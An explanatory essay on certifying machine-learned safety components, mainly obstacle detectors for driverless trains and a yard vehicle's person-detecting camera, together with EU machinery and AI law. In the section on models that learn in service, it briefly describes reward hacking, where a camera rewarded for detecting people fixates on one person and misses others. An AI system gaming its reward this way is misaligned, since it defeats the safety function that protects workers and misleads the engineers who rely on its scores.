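Hindsight distorts the results in the other direction. Once a car has dragged someone, it is easy to think of a guide word that would have led analysts to that hazard, so judging afterwards whether the analysis could have identified an event will make black-box analysis look better than it is. A fairer test would use hazard lists that companies completed and dated before their vehicles entered service. Investigators could take every injury crash in a given year, including unpublicized ones, and check whether each event was already on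 the company's list.

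## Can a learned component meet a target set from outside? Obstacle detection on driverless trains

After analysts name a hazardous event, they must set a target for it, and engineers must then show that the finished component meets that target. Researchers have attempted both steps for obstacle detection on driverless trains, where a learned component would take over a task that drivers do by eye.

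### The driver's task

Driverless metros have run for decades, including one in Paris since 1998. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) points out that these trains run on segregated tracks, with barriers against unauthorised access and screen doors on the platforms. On an ordinary railway, people can walk onto the line and trees can fall across it, so the driver watches for them and brakes. If the train has no staff on board (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4), a machine has to do this.

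*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical safety goals for obstacle detection on driverless trains. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train needs, as well as people who are in that space unintentionally or close enough for the suction of the passing train to reach them. It must also avoid unjustified emergency braking.

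In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazardous event they considered is the detector reporting "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. In their design, conventional software handles the train's reaction to a detected obstacle, and engineers can check that software by existing methods. Their hazard analysis does not cover unjustified braking.

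### Competing targets

No accepted code of practice covers a learned obstacle detector, and metros on protected tracks are a poor reference system. Analysts therefore have to estimate the risk explicitly or compare the detector with a human driver.

The German research project ATO-RISK chose a semi-quantitative form of explicit estimate. Analysts choose an accident category based on the type of train, its speed and what it might hit. They allow for any remaining barriers to harm, of which a driverless train has few, and read the tolerable hazard rate from a calibrated matrix. The project did not consider any particular technical design, so the requirement would be the same for relays and for a neural network.

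Gleirscher and colleagues used a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They report that ATO-RISK also considered SIL 3 the strictest level needed and identified conditions in which a lower level might be enough. Thomas and Conrad report a range from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. They also report that the safe.trAIn project considered a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate, and that simple estimates of human error give a rate of 10⁻³ per hour.

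To compare these figures, analysts need to know how often the detector has to act. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that a train encounters an obstacle or receives degraded images twice in 24 hours. At that rate, the targets convert as follows.

| Basis | Target as stated | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 3, upper limit | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 830,000 |
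| SIL 1, upper limit | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 8,300 |
| safe.trAIn | 1 per cent of demands | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Simple estimate of human error | 10⁻³ per hour | 10⁻³ | 1 in 83 |

The SIL 3 target is about 8,300 times as strict as the safe.trAIn target. The two targets would be equal only if a train encountered an obstacle once in 100,000 operating hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. The true gap is probably smaller, because two demands a day looks high for real obstacles, even though the figure also includes degraded images. Thomas and Conrad list the treatment of obstacle frequency among the questions still under discussion.

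The human driver's performance is also hard to use as a benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study by Lahneche and others, which found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. Many of the rest may have been unavoidable for anyone who saw the obstacle from the cab, because a train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1.1 kilometres to stop. The low figure therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector could be far from perfect and still match a driver. A fair comparison would exclude unavoidable collisions for both the driver and the machine.

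The disagreement therefore comes from accident severity, obstacle frequency and the choice of reference. None of the derivations uses information about a network's weights or training data.

### Six channels and a vote

Gleirscher and colleagues did not expect one neural network to reach SIL 3, so their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although they also allow two differently trained networks. A voting unit reports an obstacle if either channel does, and it also signals a fault if the channels disagree for long.

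A fault tree starts from an undesired event, here a missed obstacle, and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In one branch, the channels disagree but a temporary fault stops the voting unit from handling the disagreement properly. In another, both channels fail together, through their cameras or their recognition software. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that developers would build the software and hardware to SIL 4, so they left ordinary design errors out of the tree. They kept hardware faults and the recognition software's remaining inability to detect certain obstacles.

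They then built a probabilistic model of the module and calculated how its failure probability depends on the two channels' error probabilities. Camera and voting faults made little difference, so the failure probability is close to the product of the two error probabilities. For illustration, they assumed that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Published results for image classification suggested that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2 per cent.

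$$0.04\times 0.04=0.0016,\qquad \frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016\approx 1.3\times10^{-4}\text{ per hour}$$

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this second result, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Either figure is far above the limit of 10⁻⁷. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combined three modules, each with different training and different image software, and required the train to brake unless all three agreed that the track was clear. If the modules fail independently, the hazard rate is

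$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016^3\approx 3.4\times10^{-10}\text{ per hour}$$

This is nearly 300 times lower than the target. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the target, so the design needs a third.

The calculated risk is low mainly because the model multiplies the channels' miss rates together. With six independent channels, each could miss one obstacle in ten and the train would still meet the SIL 3 limit. The model also applies the assumed 4 per cent only once to each obstacle, whereas a real train takes many pictures as it approaches. Later pictures could correct an early miss, or the network could miss the obstacle in all of them.

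More channels also mean more false alarms. If each of the six wrongly reports an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the alarms do not overlap, the train will stop unnecessarily about once a week. The engineers could make each channel less sensitive, but it would then miss more real obstacles.

### Testing the trained network

Dividing the task among channels greatly reduces the testing that each one needs. By the same arithmetic as for the yard's camera, if engineers tested the whole detector from outside, it would have to detect about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss to support a failure rate of one in 830,000. A single channel that is allowed to miss 4 per cent of obstacles would have to detect only 74 without a miss.

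Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a more thorough test than counting misses. They divide the images that the network labels as obstacles into regions. Two images belong to the same region if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's answer at any point. For example, pictures of a small and a large fallen tree might share a region, while a picture of a cow might be in another.

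To find the regions, engineers treat each layer of the network as a smooth function and measure the distance between two images by how much the network's final outputs for them differ. Some layers are not smooth, so engineers replace them with smooth approximations and then need to show that the regions they find match those of the network on the train.

The test itself uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to collect every card in a set. If a random obstacle image falls into region $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of images needed to reach all $\ell$ regions is

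$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\left(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1-e^{-p_i x}\right)\right)dx$$

Testers draw images at random from a large database until they have reached every region, and repeat the process many times. With 100 equally likely regions, reaching all of them takes about 519 images on average. If a substantial number of obstacle images fit no region, the engineers retrain the network with more examples and start again.

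Otherwise, they suppose that one more kind of obstacle exists, which the network always misses and which makes up a share $p_u$ of all obstacles. They calculate how many further runs would very probably include it. If those runs don't reveal such an obstacle, they conclude with a stated level of confidence that the network has no blind spot of that size.

The regions provide evidence that the tests have reached everything the network has learned to treat as an obstacle, but they do not make a rare blind spot easier to find. If a blind spot affects one obstacle in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of including an affected obstacle at least once, the same number as in an ordinary failure-free test.

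Peleska and colleagues call this a grey-box approach because it uses the network's internal structure. They consider that structure essential for showing that the tests cover the network's neurons and layers thoroughly. Their report is part of an Airbus-led project on testing aircraft systems. They used freight trains as their example because they did not yet have adequate specifications and data for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

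The method also assumes that the image database is representative of the railway. If the database has too many trees and too few people lying down compared with the line, the calculated probabilities do not apply to the line. The random draws must be independent too, so 500 consecutive frames of the same cow do not count as 500 obstacles.

### A small common cause

Separate cameras and power supplies protect the channels against many shared hardware failures, but not against bad weather. Gleirscher and colleagues expected the cameras to detect thick fog as a series of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm as random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train.

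Two recognition programs could also judge images in a similar way and so miss the same obstacle. To check for this, Gleirscher and colleagues proposed using an explanation method to find the pixels on which each program's answer depended, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels were statistically independent. If they were not, the engineers would retrain the network or change its structure.

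The test may not measure whether the two channels fail independently. Two good detectors should both use the pixels that show the obstacle, so their explanations ought to be related. Two detectors could also use different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing against dark ballast. A more direct test would be to show both channels the same 10,000 obstacles and count how many both miss. If each channel misses 4 per cent and the misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same obstacles.

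For all three modules together, even a small dependence overwhelms the calculated result. Suppose that a share $\beta$ of each module's misses is common to all three. With $\lambda=2/24$ demands per hour and $q=0.0016$ misses per demand, the hazard rate (HR) is approximately

$$\text{HR}=\lambda\left[\beta q+\big((1-\beta)q\big)^3\right]$$

| Share of misses common to all three modules | Hazard rate per hour | Level reached |
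|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Better than the SIL 4 band |
| 0.075 per cent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | The SIL 3 limit |
| 1 per cent | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 10 per cent | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Below SIL 1 |

A common share of 1 per cent, meaning that one obstacle in 62,500 defeats all three modules, raises the hazard rate almost 4,000-fold. To stay within the limit, such obstacles must be rarer than about one in 830,000. Showing this directly would require testing with about 2.5 million obstacles, the number that redundancy was meant to avoid.

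Without strong evidence, it is hard to believe that six camera channels share so few weaknesses. They record the same scene in the same light, and their developers may have learned from the same pictures. Gleirscher and colleagues suggested adding radar and laser sensors to reduce the hazard rate further. These sensors would reduce common failures more than a seventh camera would, because they do not depend on daylight.

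The railway standards create a separate problem. EN 50129, the signalling electronics standard, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, but a trained network's blind spot is a systematic failure. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore concluded that the European railway standards alone could not support certification, and turned to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect learning. UL 4600 sets no numerical SIL requirements, so the target would still have to come from the railway's own analysis.

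On this basis they called the function "already certifiable today" for slow freight trains. That claim is too strong, because the calculation shows only that a suitable design could meet the target if the channels are as independent as assumed. The 4 per cent error rate is also an assumption, and they did not report building and testing a six-channel detector.

### From the train's requirements to the model's

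The safe.trAIn partners also wanted to connect a railway requirement to evidence about a neural network, but organised the argument around known weaknesses of machine learning. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", including wrong labels in the data, poor robustness and unreliable behaviour in unusual cases. The project aimed to show that developers had sufficiently addressed each one.

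Most of the concerns are too general to test. "Lack of robustness", for example, means something different for a regional train, which runs through fog and heavy rain, than for a vehicle inside a factory. Engineers therefore break each concern into smaller goals for the particular use and write verifiable requirements for them. For instance, they might allow heavy rain to raise the share of missed people by at most one percentage point, and then test the network on pictures taken in dry and wet weather.

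The difficult step is choosing the threshold. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole train is not always clear, and recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists decide together. No established formula converts a train-level target, for example 1 per cent of demands, into a permitted share of wrong labels, so this step relies on expert judgement rather than on calculation from the hazard analysis.

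The project assigned the requirements to phases of development so that engineers would collect evidence at the right time. Automated tools produced part of the evidence whenever developers changed the model. The main kinds of evidence differ in how much access an assessor needs.

| Evidence | Concerns it addresses | What the assessor must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the data | Bias, wrong labels, gaps, poor division into training and test sets | The data |
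| Training curves, robustness tests, explanation methods | Over-fitting, fragility, opacity | The model and its training |
| Reviews and documentation | Unsuitable performance requirements, untrustworthy data sources, poor design choices | The development records |
| Tests on the intended hardware | Slow or faulty processing | The finished device |
| Field trials, or running the detector without letting it control the train | Differences between development data and real operation | The finished device on the line |

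An assessor who treated the detector as a black box could use only the last two rows. Some of the other evidence also needs human interpretation. One tool produces three-dimensional histograms that show how complicated the relationship between inputs and outputs is in different parts of the data, and experts have to decide whether the pattern is acceptable.

Zeller and Schnitzer identified ways to address 17 of the 22 concerns. They judged one concern irrelevant, that the obstacles will change, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. However, people's clothing and the vehicles left on level crossings may look different in 20 years.

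The project could not demonstrate a solution for the remaining four concerns. Developers can measure differences between artificial and real images, but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that adequately showed these differences to be harmless. To handle unusual cases, engineers would need a way to find them within the operational domain and a monitor that reliably detects scenes unlike the training data. The project did not address how to control the different kinds of uncertainty in the model's outputs. Methods existed for detecting a change in operating data, but the partners had not applied them to this train.

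Two of these gaps also affect the coupon-collector test. If testers fill rare categories with artificial pictures, they may show only that the network recognises artificial people. They also can't draw an unusual case at random from a database that doesn't contain one.

### Smaller pieces of the operating domain

Thomas and Conrad describe a possible way to narrow the gap between the railway's requirements and the model. Engineers divide the operational domain into many small parts, which Schleiss and others call micro operational design domains. One part might cover an adult standing 300 metres ahead on straight track in light rain at dusk. For each part, the engineers write a requirement, check that the training data include those conditions, and test the detector under them.

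Explanation methods might then show which elements of the network contribute to meeting a requirement. This would partly restore the link between a requirement and its implementation, which is easy to follow in ordinary software. However, there is still no accepted measure of whether tests have covered a network's internal structure.

The division makes it less likely that an average will mask weak spots, but it requires more testing. If engineers distinguish four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, five types of obstacle and four distances, they have 240 combinations. If the detector must miss no more than 1 per cent of obstacles in each combination, the standard test of 299 trials without a miss has to be repeated for all 240, which takes 71,760 trials. Even then, the engineers may have left out something that matters, such as whether a person is lying down.

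Thomas and Conrad think that such measures, together with checks on the data, might bring a single learned component to "basic integrity", the railway category below SIL 1, or perhaps to a first level of safety integrity. The system's architecture would have to provide the rest, for instance by combining different detectors, comparing their results with maps, or monitoring the network for unfamiliar scenes. They recommend building the safety argument alongside the system and recording how uncertain each part of the argument is. Engineers could then use the weakest part to decide whether to buy another sensor or collect more data.

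### An independent conventional controller

In the design that CLEARSY described in January 2026, a conventional controller checks the learned model's proposal against rules about rail geometry. Familiar software methods would then be enough to provide the safety evidence, provided that the controller can recognise every dangerous mistake. Rules about geometry alone probably cannot catch them all. Suppose a camera sits 3 metres above the middle of a straight track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between the rails. The person hides a strip of ground that ends at about 2.3 times their distance from the camera, where it is widest, at 1.15 metres. Standard rails are 1.435 metres apart, so the camera still sees both of them along their whole length, and their gauge, curvature and parallelism are all correct even though a person is on the track.

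The controller might catch other errors, such as a model that follows the rails of the neighbouring track. Analysts could credit the controller with catching those errors and rely on another protective measure to detect a person the model misses. A laser scanner or radar that reacts to any sufficiently large object would be a natural choice, but its range would need to be at least the train's braking distance. CLEARSY's account gives no failure rates for the model or the controller, so it does not show how much of the required risk reduction the arrangement provides.

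### Approval by late 2026

In December 2023, Peleska and colleagues wrote that prototypes existed for open railways but none had achieved GoA 4 with full type certification. They thought certification was feasible for freight and metro trains but not for high-speed passenger trains, because existing obstacle detectors were reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

Since then, no railway authority appears to have announced that it has approved a learned obstacle detector as the safety function of a driverless train on an open main line. In Germany, a project has been equipping two types of train with sensors to show that driverless runs to and from sidings are technically feasible on the open network. Researchers are still working out what a detector should be tested on. *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (2026) reports interim results from a project of the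 German Centre for Rail Traffic Research that defines operating domains for automatic trains as a basis for test scenarios.

The black-box part of the work has succeeded in this first serious attempt, since every proposed target came from considering trains, obstacles, drivers and accidents. The targets are less precise than that success suggests, and differ by a factor of thousands. A lower safety objective could be justified by better data on drivers and obstacles, but not by a network's inability to meet the present one. Choosing among the targets by what the technology can do is still tempting, and Thomas and Conrad observe that lower objectives would make adequate technical solutions more viable.

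Showing that a learned component meets a target has required much more information about its development and internal workings. The safe.trAIn assessor needs the data, the training records and the model, and the Bremen method requires knowing the shape of the regions that the trained weights create. Only the independent controller would make it unnecessary to examine the network, but it must be able to detect the person between the rails by itself.

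## When must the analysis be reopened? Training data, updates and the law

The proposed targets for driverless trains all came from outside the detector, but analysts may still have to revise this kind of analysis after engineers have chosen a design. Such revisions are expected under IEC 61508, which, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, treats risk control as an iterative process in which engineers assess the risk and reduce it until it is tolerable.

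### Design decisions that reopen the hazard list

In the container yard, the analysts set a target for the stopping function before they knew whether it would use a light curtain or a camera with a trained model. Each of these hypothetical design decisions would require them to return to an earlier step.

| Design decision | What the analysts must reconsider |
|---|---|
| The vehicle will brake harder, to allow the camera more time | The container may slide off, which is a new hazard |
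| The owner raises the speed because the camera has a longer range | The chances of escape and of death, and therefore the target |
| The camera and the warning horn share a power supply | Whether the horn still counts as a separate layer of protection |
| The supplier limits the camera to daylight | What protects the workers at night |
| The owner removes the fence because the camera seems reliable | How often people enter the lane |

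Most of these problems could also arise with a light curtain, and only the shared power supply involves the system's internals. The analysts can therefore repeat most of the analysis without looking inside the system, but they can't close it before design begins.

If the supplier replaces a network with another that has the same task, range and response time, the hazard list and the target normally stay the same, and the supplier only has to produce new evidence.

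### From the hazard list to the data

Developers of a learned component also need the hazard list to decide which situations their data must contain. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, they should define the operational domain as precisely as possible and identify which parts of the data correspond to each risk. The text divides this requirement into four criteria. The yard's developers might apply them to a worker who crouches in the lane at dusk to pick up a dropped tool.

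The developers first check that every safety-relevant scenario has corresponding data. Suppose they have 40,000 pictures of people, of which 5 per cent show someone crouching and 10 per cent were taken at dusk. If posture and light were unrelated, about 200 pictures would show someone crouching at dusk. But if they staged all the crouching pictures at midday, there would be none. They can easily check this only if they have labelled each picture with both posture and light, so they need the hazard list before labelling starts.

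Under the second criterion, the test data must cover all reasonable variations of the scenario. The worker might wear a reflective vest, grey overalls or a dark jacket, face towards the vehicle, away from it or sideways, and be 5, 10 or 15 metres away. The ground may be wet or dry, and a container may or may not hide part of the worker's body. That makes 108 combinations. The technical report suggests combinatorial testing, an established way of choosing fewer cases. Nine well-chosen cases can include every pair of values, such as a dark jacket on wet ground. However, they could miss a weakness that appears only when someone in a dark jacket faces away on wet ground.

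The data must also be large and diverse enough, and the required amount depends partly on the risk reduction from the hazard analysis. Suppose that one entry in 100 involves a person crouching at dusk, and that the owner gives this scenario a tenth of the permitted failure probability of 0.002. The permitted miss rate within the scenario is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.002}{0.01}=0.02$$

The camera is allowed to miss at most one such person in 50, and the developers need 149 independent trials without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Taken literally, the criterion also requires complete coverage of the system's possible states after training. No practical test set can achieve that for a camera with a million pixels, so an assessor has to judge how much coverage is enough.

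Finally, the results must be stable under variations that a person would consider unimportant. Developers can shift a picture slightly, darken it or add noise, and check that the camera still detects the worker. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that has a known effect, or none, on the correct answer. It takes little work because nobody has to label the new pictures. Twenty variants of each of the 149 pictures give 2,980 results, but they still represent only 149 encounters.

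### Why good data do not guarantee good behaviour

A data set can meet all four criteria and still produce a poor detector. The technical report warns that a model may not learn the intended response to each risk in training, however well developers design the data.

One reason is that training usually minimises an average error. If 200 of the 40,000 pictures show a person crouching at dusk, a network that misses all of them and gets everything else right still scores 99.5 per cent. The developers can add more of these pictures, but the network may then learn a misleading clue. If the colleagues who posed at dusk always crouched beside the same orange cone, the network could rely on the cone. To find out, the developers would have to test the trained network on pictures without the cone.

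Any hazard missing from the list is likely to be missing from the data and the tests too. If nobody thought of a worker lying in the lane after a fall, the developers would have no reason to collect pictures of this or stage a trial. The camera could then pass every test, and the vehicle could still run over someone who had fainted. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends real-world testing partly because it can reveal hazards that the analysis missed. It also recommends using reported incidents to extend the test scenarios. A near miss with a fallen worker should therefore lead to a new entry in the hazard list, and then to new data and tests.

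### Frozen models, retrained models and models that learn in service

Engineers can leave a trained model unchanged, replace it with a retrained version or let it continue learning at work.

| | Hazards | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Unchanged while the site and its use stay the same | Unchanged on the same condition | Valid while real conditions resemble the tests |
| Model retrained for the same task | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged | Developers must test the new version |
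| Model that learns in service | May grow as the model acquires new behaviour | Can stay the same if the task does | Goes out of date as the model changes |

A frozen model's failure probability can change even though its weights do not. Suppose the camera misses one in 50 people who crouch at dusk and one in 1,000 of everyone else. If 1 per cent of entries involve a person crouching at dusk, the overall probability is about 0.0012, which is within the limit of 0.002. If winter raises that share to 10 per cent, the result is

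$$0.1\times0.02+0.9\times0.001=0.0029$$

The camera no longer meets its target. Engineers use the term "data drift" for such a change in the inputs. A replacement sensor can also cause drift, and according to the technical report, engineers should look for likely sources during the risk analysis.

In other cases the correct answer changes, which is called concept drift. Suppose the developers trained the camera to trigger the brakes when someone is within 6 metres. That is enough for the yard vehicle at 4 m/s, but at 6 m/s it needs 9 metres to stop. If the owner raises the speed, the camera will still trigger the brakes at 6 metres, which will sometimes be too late. The higher speed also makes collisions more deadly, so the analysts must also revise the target.

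Retraining for the same task mainly affects the evidence, since any weight may change. Waymo's school-bus recall followed a software change that made the cars mishandle a hazard they had been designed to handle. The technical report also counts compression as a modification. A supplier who removes less important weights to fit the network on a cheaper processor must analyse the possible loss of performance, even if no training images were added.

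Frequent updates therefore require a lot of testing. The staged trials for the yard's camera took 125 hours, so monthly retraining would require 1,500 hours of trials a year. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. A version slightly worse than the limit has nearly a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a miss. If the supplier tries twelve such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 46 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

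Installing an update can itself be dangerous. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says engineers should assess update procedures from the earliest stages of design, and mentions the need to know when an update is safe and how to detect a failed one. If the camera restarts while the vehicle is moving, people in the lane are left unprotected. A HAZOP team can identify this hazard before the supplier has trained any model.

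Learning in service is much harder to justify. Suppose workers press a button after each unnecessary stop, and the camera is trained to treat every press as a correction. If impatient workers also press it after justified stops, the camera could gradually learn to ignore people. The technical report describes another danger, reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A camera rewarded for detecting people might keep following someone it has already found and miss events elsewhere.

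The analysts could still require a camera that learns in service to miss no more than one person in 500 at any time, but tests of one version do not show that later versions will comply. The technical report therefore allows learning in service only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. This would allow the yard's container-counting program to keep learning. Although the person detector could not learn in service, its supplier could collect pictures from the yard, retrain the model elsewhere and install the new version after testing it.

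### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive and require manufacturers to consider such changes in advance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, mentions vision systems that detect humans as an example of AI that affects machine safety. The yard's camera is such a system. The Regulation does not cover trains, because it excludes means of transport on rail networks.

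According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates already foreseen when the machine goes on the market, as well as risks that may arise during the machine's life because its behaviour is intended to evolve. A manufacturer that plans to retrain the yard's camera every year would therefore have to analyse the retraining before the first sale. It could specify that retraining may add new clothing and lighting conditions but may not change the vehicle's speed or the required distance for detecting people.

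A later change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Suppose the yard's owner retrains the camera to ignore plastic bags, and it starts missing people who crouch. If the owner has to add a laser scanner to restore protection, the retraining probably counts as a substantial modification.

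Engineers have to act in more cases than the law requires here, since a retrained model needs new tests even if it turns out to be safer. Manufacturers could also abuse the condition about foreseen changes by stating in their documents that they will "improve the model regularly" and then claiming to have foreseen every update. A plan that lists the permitted data, the tests and the limits would be much more convincing, but the preamble does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

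Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The European Parliament's summary lists higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Baker McKenzie also lists machinery with such systems built in, but only those systems need outside assessment, not the rest of the machine.

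It is unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The Regulation's wording more naturally fits a component that changes during use, and its preamble refers to machinery that can learn new actions. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, argues that a frozen network also counts, because the model evolved during training and the results appear in operation. On this reading, most learned safety components would need an outside assessment.

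But the narrow reading would, oddly, require outside assessment mainly for safety components that learn in service, for which TR 5469 offers no method. A camera system with a frozen model might not need it, even with serious blind spots, unless another category applied. Until the authorities or courts settle this, a cautious supplier would treat outside assessment as necessary.

### Safety components under the AI Act

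The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats many safety components of regulated products as high-risk AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the rules.

An AI component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

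The test based on failure resembles a black-box analysis because it depends on consequences, not technology. It also shares a weakness with ISO 26262, the car standard, because it refers only to failure and malfunction. The yard's learned scheduler might work as intended and still double the encounters with workers. Its owner could argue that it is not a safety component, because its purpose is efficiency and nothing has failed.

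The high-risk rules will apply to safety components of products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by their use, such as certain biometric systems.

Most of the AI Act's requirements will not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, which already included the rules for cars, trains and aircraft. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act, including those on data quality, quality management and monitoring after sale. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

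The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months without them. Its general safety requirements, including the risk assessment, will still be binding during that time. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the European Union lets manufacturers use the relevant standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply with its requirements for high-risk AI.

Some organisations opposed the move. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *AI Omnibus deal* that harms from AI do not fit neatly into product safety categories. The trade union federation industriAll Europe warned of serious consequences for workers' safety and objected to the weaker definition of a safety component. For physical hazards, a single framework has the advantage that the manufacturer can analyse the camera and the vehicle together. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will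 in principle avoid two separate conformity assessments, but notes that the real effect depends on what the Commission adds. EDRi's objection is stronger for other harms, for example if the yard's camera also recorded how quickly each worker walked.

For products still directly under the AI Act, such as a lift with a learned door sensor, an update can also end a legal exemption. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining on new pictures is such a change. If it is, a company that discovers a blind spot has a reason to put off the retraining that would fix it.

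### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The laws do not specify how many pictures of crouching workers are enough, or which tests a supplier must repeat after retraining. Engineers look to standards for such details, and TS 22440 is meant to provide requirements where TR 5469 only gives information. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, described TR 5469 as a planned basis for such specifications. KAN expected it in mid-2022, but it appeared in 2024.

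The specification has three parts, none of which appears to have been published. Part 1, the requirements, is listed in Germany as an ISO/IEC project that began in February 2025, with no stage given. The stage of part 2 is unclear. Only part 3, the examples of application, has a clear public status. ISO/IEC closed the vote on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. National committees can request changes at this stage, so a supplier should not yet treat the examples as settled.

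BSI describes the series as joint work by the international committees for AI and functional safety. Part 3 will include specific details on machine learning and cover how security threats can affect safety.

KAN criticised the technical report's usage levels because they don't reflect the actual risk from the whole system. A camera that triggers the brakes is at level A1 whether the vehicle weighs 50 kilograms or 50 tonnes. Engineers who use the new specification will still need a hazard analysis to account for that difference.
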